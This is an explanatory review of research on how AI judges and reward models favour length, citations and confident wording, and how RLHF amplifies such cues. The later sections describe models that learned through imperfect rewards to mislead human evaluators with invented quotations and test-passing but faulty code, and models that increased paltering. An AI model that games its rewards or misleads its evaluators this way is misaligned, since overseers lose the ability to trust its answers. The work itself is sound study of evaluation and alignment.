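In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether AI judges prefer longer answers when the extra length adds no information. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything new, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, or two of the 23. All three judges are now obsolete, but the results show that how often judges prefer padded answers can differ greatly between models.

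Length can also distort a leaderboard. On AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

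To correct for length, they fitted this regression to the judge's preferences:

P(m beats b) = σ(θ(m) − θ(b) + φ · tanh((length(m) − length(b)) / s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x))

Here m is the tested model and b is the baseline. The θ terms measure each model's overall strength. φ measures how strongly the difference in length affects the judge's preference, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so each extra word matters less as the difference grows. A lead in length of one standard deviation gives a tanh of 0.76, and two gives 0.96. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In it, γ(x) is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently.

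Setting the length difference to zero removes the φ term. Averaging the resulting probabilities over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and the detailed version scored 51.6%.

The table shows how the correction changed the order of four models on the March 2024 leaderboard. Answer length is relative to the baseline's average.

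| Model | Length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 1.28 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual's version of Mistral | 1.23 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 23.6% | 38.1% |

Snorkel's model gave answers nearly twice as long as GPT-4's. It led GPT-4 by 11.3 points before the correction and trailed it by 8.1 points afterwards. On the full leaderboard, GPT-4 rose eight places and Snorkel's model fell eight.

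Developers can exploit the correction. If they cut a model's weak answers down to a few characters, the regression may attribute the losses to the answers' shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient, φ, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

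Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that length affected AlpacaEval's original scores more than it affected Chatbot Arena's human votes. It doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias, because Chatbot Arena's voters like long answers too.

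Li and colleagues made a similar correction to the Chatbot Arena votes with style control, a regression that adjusts for length and for the use of lists, headers and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. The original version of their post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), gives a coefficient of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each kind of formatting. A one-unit lead in length therefore raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% if the two models are otherwise equal. Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o mini from sixth place to eighth, and controlling for formatting as well moved it to eleventh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth with both controls.

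LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to include the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena acknowledges that this analysis, like the original, is observational. Style control remains in use. After andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing from the published style-controlled data, an Arena staff member updated the data and planned to automate future updates. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control in the method for its rival leaderboard.

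### Do longer answers win because they contain more?

A longer answer can deserve to win. It may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, or explain a step that the reader would otherwise miss. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects AI judges mainly through this extra information. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

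quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information the answer contains given the instruction, estimated with a statistic called conditional entropy. It tends to grow with length.

To test the role of information, researchers asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. A GPT-4 judge preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones. In other tests, the researchers kept the amount of information roughly constant and changed the answers' desirability. Answers pasted three times in a row lost to the originals, and so did long answers full of broad, unrelated details.

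When the amount of information is held fixed, a GPT-4 judge seems to give longer answers little or no advantage. The repeated-list test also suggests this for GPT-4, but not for the weaker judges. However, these are crude forms of padding, and a judge that detects an answer repeated three times may still miss a few empty sentences. Information mass also doesn't measure truth. An invented date can add as much to it as a real one, so a judge that rewards information could also reward false detail.

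Hu and colleagues did not repeat the test of pasted answers with people. The closest human evidence comes from votes on their benchmark AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word range, so length is roughly fixed but the amount of information can still differ. People preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to AlpacaEval's usual reference answers 61.6% of the time, and to references of similar length 56.0% of the time. Matching length therefore removed about half of the detailed answers' advantage over an even split.

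They use these votes to criticise length-controlled AlpacaEval, whose scores were far from the human win rates against the usual references. They argue that people's preferences really depend on length, so removing its effect afterwards is unreliable. However, length-controlled win rates are meant to estimate how answers would compare at equal length, so the votes on length-matched answers are a fairer comparison. The "enhanced" answers in the table came from a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

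| GPT-4's answers | Human votes, usual reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Human votes, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled scores differ from the votes in the first column by 7 to 24 points, but from those in the last column by only 2 to 10. The correction still looks too strong for the enhanced answers, which people preferred even at similar length. It may have removed some credit for quality that happened to come with more words.

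The extra information in longer answers also doesn't fully explain the results of Steyvers and colleagues. Their longer explanations probably did contain more information, but it didn't help readers tell which answers were correct. Someone who wants to learn about a subject can reasonably prefer fuller answers, but being more confident in those answers is still a mistake.

### Why does the effect of length vary?

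The largest effect comes from a small dataset, the 169 ResearchQA comparisons that Hou and colleagues analysed. Widening the length gap by one standard deviation raised the longer answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. In their analysis of SciArena, the same change lowered it by 1.2 points, which was not significant. Experts rated the answers in both datasets, so expertise alone can't explain the difference.

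One possible reason is that every ResearchQA comparison was between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model usually wrote longer answers that were also better in ways the regression did not measure, the regression would attribute the effect of those other qualities to length. The SciArena analysis covered 23 models and accounted for differences between them. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the annotators, data collection and answers being compared could all matter, but they did not test these explanations.

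The effect of length on SciArena also depends on the analysis. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found a coefficient of 0.141 for length, which would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. The later analysis controlled for how much of an answer's content its rival lacked, and for several features of the citations. Voters preferred answers with more unique content, by 4.2 points per standard deviation. Some of the preference for length in the first analysis may therefore have been a preference for content. The two analyses also used different statistical models and different selections of votes, which could also explain the different results.

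Even the positive coefficient on SciArena is smaller than those on Chatbot Arena (0.25) and Search Arena (0.33). SciArena removes formatting, gives both models the same passages and may have more careful voters, but the data don't show which of these differences matters.

The effect of length also depends on the kind of question. On Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.156 for factual look-ups, less than half the overall figure of 0.334. A one-unit lead in length raises the chance of winning to 54% for look-ups and 58% overall. Answers to look-ups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis. Someone who wants a date needs only a short answer, whereas an analysis can keep improving as it covers more points.

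Length could still have a large effect on whether people believe answers to factual questions, even though the preference for long answers is weaker for those questions. A Search Arena user may think a long answer is correct but vote against it because it is tedious. Steyvers and colleagues used questions with short, definite answers, and longer explanations still made participants more confident that those answers were right.

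## Do AI judges and reward models respond to the same cues?

Like people, reward models favor confident wording, and they often score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. AI judges and reward models respond less consistently to citations and length. An invented reference can change a judge's verdict, but many unnecessary references can lower an answer's score, and several recent reward models give long solutions lower scores.

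### Invented references

Authority bias is the tendency to trust a statement because it cites an authority, regardless of the evidence. Guiming Chen and colleagues reported it in AI judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the finding as judges accepting references as a sign of quality whether or not the references were relevant.

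*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in six judges. The researchers took 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets, had GPT-4 invent a plausible reference, and added it to one answer in each pair. They then counted how often the judge kept its original choice. Judges do not always repeat their own verdicts, so they also asked for a second verdict on unaltered pairs.

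| Judge | Same verdict, pair unaltered | Same verdict, reference added | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

With only 150 pairs, chance could explain the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. The measure also counts every changed verdict, including any that went against the answer with the reference. But in Ye and colleagues' case study, the judge openly favoured answers because they had citations, even fake ones.

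Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses did. When Ye and colleagues asked two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5, to look for possible sources of bias in the material, each identified the authority cue in 84% of cases.

### When references lower the score

Feuer and colleagues tried to exploit authority bias to raise a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they added references in two ways. In the first, they sorted the questions into 11 broad subjects, such as web development, and appended genuine references on the subject to each answer. In the second, they collected five to seven references that fitted GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text in a formal citation style.

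Both attempts backfired, cutting the model's score by 49% and 48%. The judge often gave "unnecessary" citations as a reason for the lower score. These are percentages of the original score, which was probably low. A model that seems to have had the same training won only 4.3% of its comparisons under the benchmark's usual judge, so losing half could mean a drop of as little as two percentage points.

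This result is compatible with the earlier ones because Ye and colleagues added a single reference invented to suit the answer, whereas Feuer and colleagues added several that suited only the general subject or another model's answer. Someone who asks for help with a chatbot that reads spreadsheets has little use for a bibliography, so a judge can reasonably penalise one. The experiment shows that adding several poorly matched references failed with one judge, but not that the judge checked any of them or that a single well-matched fake would also fail.

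The same judge was fairly lenient about errors. When Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of another model's answers, the score fell by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered the score by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The compression also removed helpful tips and turned lists into plain text, so the 63% drop was not due to length alone.

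### A 2026 test of seven judges

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The judges scored 4,500 answers from 1 to 10, first unchanged and then with surface changes that should have made them look better or worse.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge studied most closely, inserting a plausible academic citation barely changed the average score, which was 5.84 without it and 5.86 with it. Inserting "citation needed" markers, with a note that no cited source supported the claims, lowered the average to 5.05. The drop was largest on biomedical questions (1.25 points) and smallest on puzzles about social reasoning (0.32), so the markers seem to have mattered more where an answer depended on factual knowledge.

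This penalty may not have been a mistake. A human reader would also have some reason to doubt an answer whose claims were marked as unsupported. But most of the original answers presumably cited nothing either, in which case the markers only highlighted a lack of citations that was already visible to the judge.

All seven judges changed their scores more in response to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. On average, GPT-4.1 lowered its scores by 0.36 points for unfavourable cues and raised them by 0.02 for favourable ones. Qwen3 14B lowered its scores by 0.94 and raised them by 0.18. These averages also cover cues such as the supposed author and other reviewers' opinions, so they do not measure how each judge treats citations. The favourable cue that raised Llama's scores most was a bare statement that the response "has been carefully revised and professionally refined", which added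 0.77 points to an otherwise identical answer.

Experiments that insert citations into answers may underestimate how much citations affect AI judges in ordinary use. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges, which favoured answers with diverse citations more strongly than researchers did, but those answers also differed in other ways. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so these experiments do not cover the strongest current models.

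### Reward models penalise hedges

Reward models give scores without explanations, so researchers compare the scores of different answers to infer what raises a score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this for five reward models with public weights. One is a 2023 model based on the language model DeBERTa. The other four are newer and close to the best on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models can pick the better answer.

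To test hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible answers in this order:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

The table shows how far the models departed from this order on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The first column is the average across the four sets, with each set weighted equally.

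| Reward model | Preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 9.4 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 30.6 points |

Overall, every model preferred plain wrong answers to hedged versions of them. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the only exception was AllenAI's model on one set of factual questions, where it preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

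The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models preferred the plain version of the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time when they could identify that answer, and at least 99.4% when they couldn't.

Reward models also favour explicit statements of high confidence. Leng and colleagues showed this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by attaching confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and comparing the scores. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They recorded which label earned the correct answer its highest score, and whether the reward model had ranked that answer first without a label. A well-calibrated model would favour "high" mainly on questions it could answer. The correlation between the highest-scoring label and ranking the correct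 answer first was 0.35 for the best model, 0.07 for the smallest Skywork model and zero for DeBERTa.

### Some newer reward models penalise length

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, because a solution can grow longer without its final answer changing. Each problem had a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. They also had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last two columns show the results after the researchers applied a correction to the models' activations.

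| Reward model | Ordinary correct solution | Long correct solution | Ordinary, corrected | Long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a bias toward long text rather than mathematical skill. The newer models favored shorter text. AllenAI's model scored the shorter wrong solution above the long correct one 43.8% of the time, up from 18.8% when both were of ordinary length. The developers of these models had curated their training data to prevent a bias toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The model that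 expanded the solutions could also have introduced mistakes or made them harder to follow, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

On RewardBench 2, which covers a much wider range of requests, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. This is weak evidence of a bias towards length, because the longer answers may also have been better. It does suggest that the newer models mainly penalise padded solutions, not long answers in general.

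AI judges differ on length too. When Ye and colleagues lengthened answers without improving them, some judges favoured the longer versions and others were biased against them. In the earlier MT-Bench test, GPT-4 resisted the padded lists that misled two weaker judges.

### Projecting a cue out of a reward model

The correction changes a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. The model calculates its score from the activations at the end of the text, which form a vector, or list of numbers, called h. If a cue shifts h in a consistent direction, researchers can find that direction and remove it from h without retraining the model.

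Fein and colleagues first collect pairs of texts that differ in the cue, such as hedged and plain versions of the same answers. They average the vectors for each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of one. This gives the direction p. They then replace each vector h with

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Setting α to 1 removes all of it.

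Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, p is (0.6, 0.8), and a plain answer has the vector h = (2, 1). Then p · h is 2, so the method subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0.8, −0.6). If hedging the answer moves its vector one unit along p, to (2.6, 1.8), then p · h is 3, and subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) again leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two versions therefore get the same score. The method also removes any real difference between answers that lies along p.

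Applied to hedging, the correction brought the average loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers close to zero. Afterwards, the models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. Their preferences also depended more on whether they could identify the correct answer. On a large set of exam questions, they preferred the plain version of the correct answer 58% to 75% of the time when they could identify it, and 34% to 50% when they couldn't. They therefore still preferred a needless hedge on a fair number of correct answers they could identify.

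The length correction recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the newer models, but its effect on Skywork-Llama-8B was small and not significant. It only returned DeBERTa to chance, because the correction removes a misleading cue without improving the model's ability in mathematics. General performance hardly suffered, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 staying at 70.1% after the hedging correction and falling to 69.3% after the length correction.

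Removing too much can destroy useful information. For the confidence labels, full removal raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. Half-strength removal left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation almost unchanged. In that model, the directions that encoded stated confidence evidently also carried information about whether the answer was right.

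The method also failed on a more complex bias, reward models' tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Reducing agreement with users' wrong suggestions tended to reduce agreement with their correct ones too.

### Locating bias inside AI judges

Xu and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B to score answers as judges, and studied their activations. The activations for the original answers formed a tight cluster, and those for most answers with added cues fell well outside it, whether the cue was favourable or unfavourable. Each kind of cue moved the activations in its own few directions, which became more distinct in later layers.

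The researchers tested whether these directions affect scores by adding and subtracting them while the judge was working, for three kinds of unfavourable cue, including a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Adding a cue's direction while the judge scored an unaltered answer lowered the score about as much as the cue itself would. Subtracting it when the answer had the cue restored the score to near its original level. A random change of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result does not come from disturbing the model alone. A direction for one cue also worked less well for a different cue.

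These experiments show that the directions are enough to change a score, but Xu and colleagues do not claim that judges always reach their biased scores through them. The researchers estimated the directions from answers whose scores had moved substantially, so the findings are clearest for cases in which the cue worked.

A simple detector built on these directions in the judge's activations also predicted which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. On three benchmarks not used to build it, the detector ranked an affected answer as riskier than an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. The detector requires access to the judge's activations, which outside users of most commercial models don't have.

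### Which cues do people and models share?

Confidence is the clearest shared cue, since hedges also tend to make people doubt an answer. Reward models seem far more averse to hedging, but this is partly because of how they work. Suppose people choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that learned this preference perfectly would score the plain version higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The plain version would then win every comparison of scores, so a reward model can favor plain answers nearly 100% of the time without preferring them strongly. Better evidence of a strong preference is that the penalty for hedging so often outweighed the credit for correctness.

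People and models agree less about length. Human voters usually favour longer answers, as DeBERTa did, but the newer reward models show that developers can reverse this preference for at least some kinds of answer. A model trained on human choices therefore does not have to end up with the same biases as people.

Citations are the hardest cue to compare. Members of the public trusted cited answers modestly more, and invented references changed some AI judges' verdicts, though the direction of the change is not always known. The experiments on reward models did not vary citations or precise numbers. AI models rely on impossible statistics when they weigh conflicting sources, but that task differs from scoring an answer.

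### Would search tools help a judge?

None of these experiments gave the judge or reward model a search tool, so they do not measure how much one would help. The benefit probably depends on the cue. A judge that can search could find that a reference does not exist or that a real page does not support the claim, although AI checkers given the source text vary widely in accuracy.

Search could also help a judge choose a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one, by showing which is correct. If both answers are wrong and only one includes a warning to the reader, search would not settle the choice unless the judge also gives credit for the warning.

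## Does training against such raters amplify the cues?

Training can turn raters' slight preference for a cue into a large change in how often a model uses it. The evidence is strongest for length. It is less clear that ordinary RLHF makes models' wrong answers more convincing, because the best-known experiment on this question had serious flaws.

### How a small preference grows

RLHF usually raises the reward model's score while penalising the model for drifting away from its starting point. For a prompt x, training tries to maximise

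average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R(x, y) is the score of answer y, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model does. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and β sets how much drift costs. Combining the two terms gives

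−β · average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to the bottom of the fraction. A divergence is never negative, so the best result comes from making the two distributions equal:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

Suppose a model can answer in a plain style or a confident one, and both are equally accurate. Before training, it uses the confident style 20% of the time. The reward model gives that style a bonus of 0.3, which under the Bradley–Terry model means raters choose the confident answer 57% of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. The odds go from 1:4 to about 5:1, so the confident style's share rises from 20% to 83%, with no change in accuracy.

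| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the reward model stays fixed, and that every confident answer gets the same bonus and otherwise scores the same as a plain one. Real training stops earlier and a real model can't represent every distribution, so the actual shift could be smaller. Some developers drop the drift penalty, in which case the formula no longer applies and nothing in the objective stops the model from using the favoured style in every answer.

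Training amplifies correctness in the same way if the reward model can detect it. Suppose 60% of the starting answers in each style are correct, and the reward model scores correct answers 0.1 higher. The share of correct answers then rises to 80%, while the share of confident answers also grows. If the reward model cannot detect correctness, the share of correct answers stays at 60%. Accuracy can also fall. In an extreme case where all the correct answers are plain and all the wrong ones are confident, the wrong answers score 0.2 higher overall, and accuracy drops from 60% to 17%.

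### When does a rater's bias carry over?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalise this argument. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If the feature appears in a share p of the starting answers, training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

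where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(R/β) for answers with and without the feature, and Z is the average for all answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) In the example above, the change is 0.16 × (20.1 − 1) / 4.8, or 63 points.

The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. When the drift penalty is strong, the feature spreads if answers that have it score higher on average. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can determine whether the feature becomes more or less common, even if the average scores favor the opposite result.

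A majority preference among raters also doesn't guarantee amplification, because occasional strong rejections of bad answers can outweigh a widespread mild bias. Under a strong penalty, whether training amplifies a feature depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the answer that has it. Suppose they choose that answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons but only 5% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it contains a glaring error. The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or −0.11, so training would make the feature rarer.

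Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

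Best-of-N selection can amplify a cue as much as training does. In the example with two styles, the chance that at least one of eight answers is confident is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If the answers are otherwise equal, selection will always return a confident one when the eight include one, however small the reward model's bonus for confidence is.

### What happened to length

In an early study of this effect, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and artificial preferences between replies that a model wrote under different instructions (RLCD). To separate length from other improvements, they compared the rewards of answers in the same length range before and after training.

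| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but training more than doubled the length of answers, and almost the whole gain in reward came from the added length. Part of this amplification arose in the reward model, before the language model's training began. Within groups of eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. It had learned little from most of the comparisons, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer.

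Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, nearly matching the 58% for the learned reward. Longer text was not the only reason, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a higher average length (141 tokens, compared with 118) but a win rate of only 48%. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

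*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes the same problem in a larger model. For tasks that simple rules could not check, the developers used reward models that compared answers with a reference. These reward models gave higher rewards to longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The developers tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and different model designs, but such fixes often failed during reinforcement learning.

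The MiniMax-M1 developers therefore monitored answer length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without better results. *MiniMax-M1* does not report how far length drifted before each correction. The training had no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimum does not directly apply.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained Qwen3 models on prompts from Arena, using a Skywork reward model and GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows the results on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, the two benchmarks with AI judges described earlier.

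| Model and benchmark | Score before | Score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 | 90.6 | 1,171 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 | 53.5 | 778 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 | 85.8 | 1,139 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 | 33.9 | 737 | 1,993 |

The extra length was not necessary for the improvement. When Li, Lou and colleagues scaled down the rewards for longer answers, the 8B model scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell as its answers grew to nearly three times their original length. But these scores measure what AI judges prefer, so they do not show whether the longer answers were more or less accurate.

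The Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised padded mathematics solutions, but a test on one kind of answer can't rule out a preference for length in another.

Training can also increase vaguer kinds of padding. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on several benchmarks. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words (vague qualifiers) and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The rise in weasel words suggests that a model can please raters without sounding more definite.

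### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that standard training made models more convincing when they were wrong. This is a more serious problem than longer answers that waste readers' time.

In their main task, the language model Llama 2 7B answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena and another that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per question to decide which option was correct, with the passage in front of them.

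The second task was programming. The model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, which imitated the few simple tests that people had written in a pilot study. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table shows how people's judgments changed after the model's training. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

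| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. With the second reward model, people did worse than if they had guessed.

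Several cues seem to have contributed. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong option with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The starting model invented evidence too, but evaluators often noticed that it was irrelevant or made no sense. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, whereas the starting model sometimes defended one option and then the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators wrote but failed others.

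As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. Both reward models for the question task received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could score whether the argument sounded good but not whether it matched the text.

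The language model lacked most of the passage as well. The code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can take 4,096. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to identify the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time, whichever option that was. Before training, the model already chose option B in 88.5% of cases.

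These faults make the result less surprising. A reward model without access to the passage gives correct answers little or no extra reward, and a language model without access to it can't reliably produce them. Training can then raise the score mainly by making the argument sound better.

The critics repaired the set-up that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a change from about 52% to 50% in the original. (Their appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%. A figure so far below chance probably includes responses that ran out of space before giving an answer.)

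The critics then kept the new model and prompts but hid the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full text mattered. They add that reward hacking did not return, meaning that the reward did not rise while accuracy fell. But Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rose with little gain in correctness, so a run in which the reward rises and accuracy barely moves is closer to their claim than the critics' definition suggests.

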